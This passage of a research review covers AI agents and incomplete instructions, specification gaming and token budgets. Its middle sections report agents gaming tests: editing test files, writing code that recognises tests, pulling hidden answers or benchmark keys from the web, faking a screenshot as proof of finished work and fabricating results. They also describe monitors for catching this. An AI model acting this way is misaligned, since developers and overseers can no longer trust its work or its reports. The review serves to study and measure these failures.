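| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

By asking questions, most models recovered more than half of the success they had lost to incomplete instructions, but none returned to its original level. Opus 4.5's success fell most when constraints or inputs were missing, and asking about these brought the largest gains. Missing context barely lowered its success, though only about a dozen variants tested this.

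GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and asking raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the office tasks, asking added only 4 to 7 points for any model.

These results probably overstate how often agents ask for missing information in ordinary use, because the researchers told the agents that the task might lack critical details and that they should ask for them.

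### Do agents notice what is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly with 500 reports of real software bugs. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vaguer summary, and another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full report, played the user. Agents almost never asked questions without encouragement, but when the researchers required them to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

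In a second experiment, the agents received either a full report or a vague one and had to decide whether to ask questions. With only a mild reminder that it could ask, Sonnet 4 asked unnecessary questions on 8% of the full reports and failed to ask on 44% of the vague ones. With a prompt emphasising that questions were critical to success, these rates fell to 3% and 18%. The same prompt made Llama 3.1 70B ask questions on nearly every report, including 93% of the full ones. A stronger prompt can therefore make an agent ask more without making it better at recognising when it needs to. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at repairing software as Sonnet 4, never asked.

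A vague bug report is visibly vague from the start, but many gaps only show up once the work has begun. For example, an analyst might open a database and find seven columns that could each be the "overall" rating. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, each built around three to five such gaps. An agent can pass a task only if it resolves all of them. The table again gives pass@3.

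| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |

The all-or-nothing scoring accounts for part of this collapse. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each gap independently, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task on a single attempt only 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that agents almost never passed by guessing, so the test is much harsher than everyday instructions. Even so, Opus 4.6 missed nearly two-thirds of the gaps in the software tasks, and GPT-5.4 missed nearly three-quarters.

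Agents rarely chose to stop, either. Opus 4.6 was the only model that described tasks as infeasible in its reasoning. But in 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

Training can help agents ask better questions and complete more tasks. Trinh and colleagues showed this with Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With these values, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, since 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75. The model also received a reward based on the share of gaps it found. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

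### When the answer comes late

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 of the LHAW variants in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They first measured how many actions each agent needed with the full instruction. Then they switched off the tool for asking and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format".

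The researchers expected the value of an answer to fall as more of the agent's work came to depend on the missing information. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on it, their model is:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

If 40% of the agent's actions so far depend on a wrong guess, the answer is worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. Gulati and colleagues predicted that C(t) would rise fastest for goals, because the goal shapes almost everything an agent does. They expected it to rise more slowly for inputs, because only some steps use the data and an agent can often find the right source by exploring.

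The table shows pass@3 across all cases, where a case is one model on one task.

| Test and missing information | Cases | Full instruction | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
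| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Delay did the most harm when the instruction for an MCP-Atlas task left out the goal. Nearly all the benefit of an answer was gone by halfway through the task. In one task, the user wanted a file for spreadsheet analysis, but all the models assumed the format was JSON. An early message corrected this at once. When the message came at the halfway point, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished the job in the wrong format.

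Gulati and colleagues' results mostly don't support their conclusion that an answer in the second half of a run leaves an agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer 90% of the way through was much better than none for all three kinds of information in the table. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about goals made almost no difference, and the drop from 33% to 25% for late answers about inputs amounts to about two cases out of 28. The samples are also too small to show much about how the benefit of an answer declines over a run.

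Early answers are best, but an agent can't always ask early. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 ask questions but not look at the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A sensible policy would be to confirm the goal before starting and ask about the data after a quick look at it. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* did something similar, exploring the software first and asking only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

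Agents that could choose when to ask for missing information usually asked late. In 300 runs of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues had recorded much higher rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on the same benchmark. Both groups told the agents that information might be missing, so how often a model asks evidently depends a good deal on the choice of tasks and the scaffold.

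### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often add missing details as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in chat rather than in agents. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. The simulated user might begin a maths problem with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mention that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes.

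Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message restored 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction over just two messages was enough to lower performance. Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then stick to their first answer when new details contradicted it.

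Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate lost ability from lost consistency:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, or roughly how well the model does on a good run.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good and bad runs.

The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less dependably. Their aptitude fell by 16% on average, and their unreliability more than doubled.

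This split depends partly on the measures. Four of the six kinds of task are scored only as right (100) or wrong (0). If a model drops from ten correct runs out of ten to two, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The whole decline counts as lost consistency, although the model now fails 80% of the time. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same measures to question answering that allowed partial scores. Good and bad runs both got worse when models had no documents to consult, but mainly the bad runs got worse when software retrieved documents for them.

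Reminding the model of earlier details helps somewhat. GPT-4o averaged 93% on four of the tasks with full instructions and 59% when the information was spread over several messages. Repeating all the earlier details in every message raised the lower score to 65%, and restating everything at the end raised it to 77%. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new one with everything in a single message.

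Newer models have the same weakness, though it has shrunk a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports losses of at least 31% on maths problems, but training the models on such conversations recovered 75–100% of the gap. So the problem doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of language models.

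*ToolTurns* (November 2026) tests models that use tools, which is closer to agents' work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups that depended on the earlier conversation. Each follow-up is a new request rather than a missing piece of the first, so this isn't a direct replication. The model that judged the answers also wasn't given the tool results from earlier requests, which may have lowered the follow-up scores.

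An agent can misinterpret an instruction that leaves nothing out. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR didn't count the misreadings in its account, so the result shows only that the problem persisted in a very capable model. A rule about when to ask for clarification is little help here, because an agent that has misread an instruction may not realize it needs to ask.

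### How many questions are too many?

People delegate work so they don't have to think about it. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task when Vijayvargiya and colleagues required it to ask. At that rate, someone who delegates 20 tasks a day would have 120 questions to answer, and it might be quicker to do some of the work by hand.

Agents also ask many poor questions. On HiL-Bench, 54% of Opus 4.6's questions about databases were relevant to a real gap, but only 26% of its questions about software were. At 26%, the question about the $30 run would save only about 78 cents on average, so it would no longer be worth $1. In the LHAW study, a language model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to ask for too little, at 31% compared with 21% for GPT-5.2.

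An agent can adjust how often it asks questions if it is told how much the user's time is worth. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and ran it 300 times with each. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and achieved 56% of the tasks' intermediate goals. With no description, it asked 186 questions and achieved 63%. When they described a supervisor sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and achieved 65%.

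The extra questions brought diminishing gains. If a question costs $1 and partial progress earns a proportional share of the task's value, the first 62 extra questions pay for themselves when a completed task is worth more than about $3, and the next 80 do so only when it is worth more than about $12. So the objection to frequent questions is right for low-value tasks but much weaker for high-value ones. An agent can also avoid a question by reducing the cost of an error, for example by holding a seat for a day before paying for it.

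### Simulated users

In all these experiments, a language model or a script stood in for the user. It had the complete instruction and always answered at once. A real traveller might be asleep, get annoyed, answer a different question, or not know what she wants until she sees the prices. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users. Some agents asked about details of the code that a person reporting a bug would be unlikely to know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses this by measuring which questions users can answer and which missing details affect success, and training a model on both.

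Simulated users can also make agents look worse than they are. HiL-Bench's simulated user replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match a gap on its list, whereas a colleague might volunteer something useful. The gaps themselves may be unusually severe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real bug reports that were vague to begin with. The real reports contained more code snippets, error messages and other technical details, which an agent could use to work out what was missing.

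## What happens when the stated goal differs from the intended one?

An instruction can be complete and still fail to capture what the user wants. Suppose a developer at the airline has a function that reads flight dates, and it fails a test because it reads 07/03 as 3 July instead of 7 March. She tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. The agent changes the expected answer in the test file to 3 July. Every test now passes, as she asked, but the function still misreads the date.

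When the stated goal differs from the intended one, an agent can satisfy the letter of a goal or test while missing its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming or, especially when it happens during training, reward hacking. METR calls it cheating when it happens in a test. It doesn't require a language model or anything like a wish to deceive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early program that steered a boat in a virtual race. The program sped in circles collecting power-ups and never completed the course.

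### Gaming or an honest mistake?

The edited test doesn't prove that the agent gamed the task. The agent may have found American-style dates elsewhere in the airline's software, concluded that the test was out of date and corrected it. The developer could have prevented such a misreading by stating which format the airline uses.

The agent's final message offers some evidence, because an agent that honestly thought the test was wrong would have no reason to leave the edit out of its report. Its written reasoning can be more revealing. Rogero quotes a model that OpenAI was training, which planned to "fudge" a task by making a check always return true. But reasoning can also make gaming look innocent. In a 2026 study that Rogero cites, 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

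In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database program use the new names of two settings instead of the old ones, but a test expected the old name to take priority. The model wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". The researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

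Experiments can separate the two explanations better than a single record can. Researchers can state the rule plainly and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, a misreading was a likely cause, and if it continues, a misreading is much less plausible. Researchers can also set tasks that cannot be passed honestly.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues built such tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems. They had a language model alter the tests in two ways:

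- In the one-off version, it changed a single expected answer. A test of a function that recognises prime numbers might now require 7 not to be prime.
- In the conflicting version, it kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so the same input had to give two different answers.

To check the altered repairs, they ran the original human solution and an empty one against the new tests, and discarded any task that either could pass. This left 349 repairs and 103 programming problems in each version. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so an ideal agent would score zero.

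GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%, while GPT-4.1 rarely passed. Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement over its older ones. The setting also mattered a great deal, as GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems.

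The conflicting version gives clearer evidence. In the one-off version, the tests agree with each other, so an agent might take them as a newer statement of what the developer wants. It can't read them that way when one test requires 4 and the next requires 5. Some of the 22-point gap between GPT-5's two scores on repairs may come from the model trusting the tests in good faith, although the conflicting tasks may also be harder to game.

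The methods also suggest that many of the passes did not come from misreading. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite instructions not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. They wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, created objects that counted as equal to any text, and recorded earlier events so that the same input could give a different result later.

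These rates count only successful gaming, so an agent that tried to cheat and failed scored the same as one that stopped and reported the contradiction.

### What clearer instructions change

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting programming problems. GPT-5 gamed 92% of them with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

The loosest prompt asked the agent to both follow the written task and pass all the tests, which was impossible. Both models stayed above 85% even when the prompt dropped the demand to pass the tests. The strictest prompt also told the agent to stop if it found a contradiction, identify the flawed test and not adapt the code to it.

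The same kind of wording did much less for the repairs. GPT-5's rate was 66% with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one, and Opus 4.1's was 55% and 50%. Agents rarely stop on their own when an instruction is incomplete, and the same seems to be true when it is impossible. Giving them an explicit option to stop worked better than strict wording. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a phrase that handed the task to a person and ended the run, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

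Developers can also restrict what the agent can do. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, honest tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, the simplest trick, though an agent could still write code that recognised them. Letting agents submit repeatedly, with feedback on which tests had failed, raised the average success rate on honest repairs from 80% to 83% and the average gaming rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

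### How often do 2026 models game their tests?

Gaming was still common in the models of early and mid-2026. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the model's system card, the document OpenAI publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

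The cheating made it almost impossible to give a single figure for the model's time horizon. METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is sometimes too harsh, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving these runs out avoids both assumptions but removes data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best models of the time.

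Other figures from 2026 vary widely, partly because they count different things:

- Among successful runs on METR's hardest tasks early in the year, 16% involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.
- Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, another set of METR tasks, according to Rogero. This figure includes attempts at cheating that failed.
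- The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It judged that 63% of the successful repairs retrieved a known solution instead of working one out, Rogero reports.

The last figure is the hardest to interpret. A programmer who found a published fix for a bug would be right to use it. But when an agent does this, its score measures how well it searches, and a developer with a new bug needs an agent that can repair it without a published answer.

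All of these rates also depend on detection. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for gaming in records known to contain it. The models caught 86–89% of cases on the programming problems but only 42–65% on the repairs. METR's monitor caught 95% of a collection of known cases, but such a collection leaves out any that nobody has spotted.

It isn't clear that more capable models are more likely to game tasks. Rogero found that they tended to game more in Cursor's results, except for GPT models, and in *ImpossibleBench*, except for Claude models, but that a third benchmark, SpecBench, showed the reverse. Task difficulty has no consistent effect either. Zhong and colleagues saw more gaming on tasks whose original versions were easy, while another study found that models which behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder variants. These results are compatible because an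 agent that quickly understands the software has more time to find a trick when the task is impossible, but less need for one when it can easily solve the task.

The models in these studies all came out before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the rates may not apply to the best agents of late 2026.

### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes the test, rather than the agent, is at fault. Nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks had this problem, and the Princeton group dropped them.

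A faulty answer key distorts measures of calibration as well as the success rate. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of 100 flight changes, and an agent gets 90 of the changes right. It will pass about 81, because about nine of its correct answers will disagree with the key. If it reports 90% confidence each time, it is perfectly calibrated but will look overconfident by about nine percentage points. The Princeton researchers saw a similar effect when they removed the tasks with grading errors, as predictability scores improved for almost every model. Safety scores also improved, perhaps because a badly written task can leave an agent with no way to satisfy both the rules and the request. The removed tasks may also have been harder, which could explain some of the gain.

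An agent that copied the faulty key would score 100 because it would also match the ten wrong answers, while an honest agent could hardly get above 90. A score that is too good can therefore be a sign of gaming on a test with known errors. Zhong and colleagues in effect extended this idea to a whole test by making every task impossible to pass without gaming.

In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to game or the scoring contained errors.

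Cheating and flawed tasks both had a large effect on METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14, about 4% of all runs. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR then reviewed many failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. Leaving out those tasks raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

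The two corrections nearly cancel out, but if METR had removed the faulty tasks and counted the cheating as success, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, roughly twice the official figure. METR also warns that its search for faulty tasks was biased because it examined only failures. The search would have missed any scoring error that let bad work pass.

Even a sound set of tests covers only part of what a developer wants. METR (2025) hid the tests from agents working on real software and had people judge whether each change was fit to merge without substantial extra work. Hiding the tests made gaming them much less likely, so most of the gap between people's judgments and the automatic scores must come from requirements that the tests don't cover.

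### How agents found the GAIA answers

Agents can also get a high score by finding the answers. The Princeton researchers audited the scaffold they had used for GAIA, the benchmark of general assistant tasks, and found three leaks:

1. The file that held each question also held the correct answer. The software passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder and read the whole file. The researchers removed the answers from these files.
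2. Many tasks came with attachments, and the location of each attachment on the computer included the name "gaia-benchmark". An agent could infer from this that it was taking a well-known test. The researchers removed the name.
3. Copies of the GAIA answers are available online, and many tasks require web browsing. In many cases, agents had gone straight to a site that hosted the answers. The researchers blocked the common ones.

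The leaks could also combine, since an agent that knows the benchmark's name knows what to search for. But Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out without being told that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search test, then looked for the answers online and tried to decode them. Anthropic found two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

Whether looking up an answer counts as gaming depends on what the agent has reason to believe. GAIA agents have to search the web, so one that searches for a question and finds a page with the answer has arguably done its job. An agent that goes directly to a file of benchmark answers is much harder to defend. Both lookups have the same effect on the accuracy score, and both can also make the agent appear more consistent than it is, because it will probably find the same answer on every run.

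The same audit also found faults that lowered agents' scores. A missing software component made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and they could read files from restricted folders but not write to them. Leaked answers could therefore raise a GAIA score while a broken tool lowered it, and nobody could have detected either effect from the score alone.

### Bad instructions or bad aims?

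One interpretation is that the instruction is to blame for gaming. The airline's developer asked for passing tests when she wanted correct dates, and the agent did what she asked. The strongest evidence for this is that GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it what to do about a contradiction. METR also believes that its scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how much cheating it sees.

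The other reading is that the agent aims at the wrong thing, so a better instruction would help only somewhat. According to Rogero, METR in 2025 added several different instructions to a task on which models cheated in 80% of runs. "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When the instruction asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. It is hard to attribute the cheating to a misunderstanding when the instruction explicitly forbids it.

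Some agents also hide what they did, which they would have no reason to do if they were just confused. Secure AI Now describes an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof of finished work. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and widened the margin of error on its own estimate so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight".

Training can explain such aims without any deliberate plan by the model. Reinforcement learning rewards a trick that passes an automatic check just as it rewards an honest solution. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what o3 had learned in training by giving it different beliefs about what the user and the grading program preferred. Rogero reports that when these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and that this tendency grew as training went on.

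Both readings can be true of the same agent, in proportions that seem to differ between models. One way to estimate them is to give the agent a clear instruction and an option to quit, then measure how much gaming remains. By that measure, most of GPT-5's gaming on the conflicting repairs was avoidable, since only 9% was left. Much more of Opus 4.1's gaming remained, so a poor instruction is a weaker explanation for it. The estimate is rough because agents that quit ended their run at once and had no further chance to cheat.

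Who can fix the problem depends on which reading is right. The airline's developer can write a better instruction, lock the test file and read the agent's changes before she accepts them. Changing what the model aims at is up to the company that trains it. Anthropic found that a model which learned to game its training tasks also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. One of the more successful remedies, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that gaming is allowed, so that gaming a task doesn't teach it to disobey. According to Rogero, researchers don't yet understand well why this works, and later tests have found gaps in it.

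## What do agents do when tokens or money run short?

An agent can understand its goal and pursue it honestly but still fail because it runs out of tokens or money. This risk is highest in long runs, because each step costs more than the one before.

### Why long runs are expensive

Because the scaffold resends the whole history at every call, the model has more to read at each step. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens, made up of some reasoning, a tool call and its result. The model then reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the fiftieth. Over n steps, it reads:

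2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

An agent therefore reads about 2.6 million tokens in a 50-step run and about 40 million in a 200-step run, which is almost 16 times as many tokens for four times as many steps.

Caching lowers the price of the repeated text. When a model processes a prompt, the server can store the intermediate calculations and reuse them if the next prompt begins with the same text. Companies that sell access to models charge less for these cached tokens. If the discount were 90%, the 200-step run would cost as much as 4.4 million ordinary tokens. It would still cost about 13 times as much as the 50-step run at the same discount, because caching doesn't reduce the amount of repeated text.

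In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a web-search agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one that kept old search results and web pages in its history and one that discarded them. Keeping them raised the number of cached tokens per question from about 393,000 to 918,000, but the cost rose only from about $1.10 to $1.20. Accuracy was practically the same.

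Compaction shortens the history. If the scaffold replaced the history with a 5,000-token summary after every 50 steps, the model would read about 11 million tokens over the 200-step run instead of 40 million. But a server can normally reuse its calculations only up to the first change in the prompt, so if a summary replaces the middle of a history, the server has to process everything after it again, even text that hasn't changed.

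At the chip company NVIDIA, Devoto, Vem and colleagues tested a way to reduce this waste (*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, 2026). Their software reused the old calculations for the unchanged text after a summary. For one open model, this saved 4–15% of the computation needed to read each prompt and did not measurably change accuracy.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

| Limit | What it restricts | Typical failure |
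|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Tokens or money for the whole task | The run ends before the agent delivers anything |
| Cap on tool calls | The number of searches, bookings and other actions | The agent uses up its calls on the wrong step |
| Context window | The amount of text the model can read at once | The agent loses an instruction |

The traveller's flight change could fail in all three ways. With a spending cap, the agent might compare 30 flights in detail and reach the cap before it books one. With a cap of ten tool calls, it might use nine to search Saturday fares, then discover that a change takes two more. If the context window is small, the scaffold might compact the conversation and shorten "Saturday morning, but I can't leave home before eight" to "wants a Saturday morning flight". The agent would then book the 6:15 flight, even though it had plenty of money and tool calls left.

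Raising one limit doesn't help with another. The 200-step run would be no cheaper with a larger context window, and if a summary left out an instruction, raising the spending cap would not bring it back.

*Context Language Models* (2026) tests for the third failure. In one task, an agent with a 32,768-token window receives blocks of text of about 4,000 tokens each. Each block contains two to eight lines that the agent must keep word for word, among 140 lines of filler. The required lines never take up more than half of the usable space, so if the agent loses one, the cause is poor management rather than lack of room.

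A scaffold can also free up space without rewriting the conversation. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes removing only stale material, such as old tool results. This is safer for the traveller's instruction because it is in her message, not in a tool result.

### Showing agents what they have left

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether web-search agents make good use of a larger budget of tool calls. They gave the agents a tool to search and a tool to open pages, and capped how many times an agent could use each. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp.

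| Cap per tool | Remaining calls shown | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 calls added less than half a search per question on average. Agents usually stopped because they judged an answer good enough or concluded that they were stuck.

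The researchers then added a tracker that showed the agent, after each result, how many calls it had used and how many remained. With only ten calls per tool, the agent with the tracker did as well as the agent without it did with 100, at 31% lower cost. When both had 100 calls, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved similarly, from 12.2% to 14.0%. These gains are small, given that Gemini's accuracy varied by about a point between repeated runs.

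The tracker also included advice to try three to five varied searches at once while agents had at least 70% of their calls left, and a single focused search once they had less than 30%. The advice may therefore have contributed as much to the gains as the running count did.

The tracker made the most difference in programming. On 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash could make at most 50 tool calls per task. The tracker raised its success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%, with almost no change in calls or cost. Without the tracker, the agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average, so it probably hit the cap in many runs before submitting a repair. An agent that can tell the cap is near has a chance to submit what it has. This would also explain why the gain was smaller with a cap of 70 calls, from 63% to 70%.

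The results on τ²-bench's shop tasks are harder to explain. With a cap of 50 calls, the tracker raised pass^4 from 26.3% to 36.0%, but agents used fewer than seven calls on average with or without it, so they had no need to ration them. The tracker's advice may have improved their work in some other way, or chance may have played a part, since the difference is 11 tasks out of 114.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which makes the agent write a plan and check every proposed answer against the clues in the question. The agent then accepts the answer, keeps working or starts again, depending on the result and the remaining budget. BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice as many as the ordinary agent, but it cost about $1.10 per question instead of 10 cents. BATS also did better in a fairer comparison, against running the ordinary agent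 many times at similar cost and taking the most common answer.

### Planning when tools cost money

When every call has a price, a cheap tool that often fails can cost more than an expensive one that works. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 765 tasks from the StableToolBench benchmark. Each task had a budget of 50 units, and each tool had a random price between 5 and 50 units per call. An agent that overspent failed the task, however good its answer.

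Even when told the prices and their spending so far, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%. The researchers attributed this to repeated retries and unproductive exploration.

Their planner, INTENT, examines each call before the agent makes it:

1. The agent proposes a call and explains what it wants from it.
2. A language model trained to imitate tools makes up a satisfactory result. The agent carries on from there, with every later call also succeeding, until it reaches an answer. This shows which calls the agent is planning to make.
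3. Another model estimates the chance that each of these calls would really give the agent what it wants.
4. The planner estimates the cost of the whole plan, including retries. If the agent can afford it, the call goes ahead. If not, the planner blocks the call and shows the agent the plan with the estimated chances, so that the agent can look for a cheaper route.

The cost estimate is:

γ × (c₁/ρ₁ + c₂/ρ₂ + …)

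Here c is the price of a call, ρ is its chance of success, and γ sets how cautious the planner is. Dividing by ρ accounts for retries, because a call that works half the time takes two attempts on average. Suppose a flight search costs 5 units and works half the time, while a booking costs 20 units and works 80% of the time. The listed prices add up to 25, but the expected cost is 5/0.5 + 20/0.8 = 35. If the agent has 30 units left and γ is 1, the planner blocks the search, so the agent doesn't end up with a list of flights and too little money to book one. Lowering γ to 0.8 makes the planner less cautious. The estimate becomes 0.8 × 35 = 28, and the search goes ahead.

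| Method | Solved by GPT-4.1 mini | Solved by GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Tree search that drops unaffordable branches | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| BATS | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

The last three methods never overspent because software blocked any call that would have exceeded the budget. A developer who only wants to enforce a budget doesn't need a planner. INTENT's contribution is that it solved more tasks within the budget.

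INTENT used about three times as many tokens as simply showing the agent tool prices and its spending, but the experiment didn't charge for tokens. INTENT is therefore most useful when tools cost much more than tokens. The tool prices were also invented, and both models tested are small ones from 2025.

### Loops of failed actions

In 2023, people often complained about paying for AutoGPT when it got stuck, and GPT-4.1 mini's retries show that the problem persisted in later agents. It is much less clear how often the best agents of late 2026 get stuck this way, because the experiments on priced tools used weaker models.

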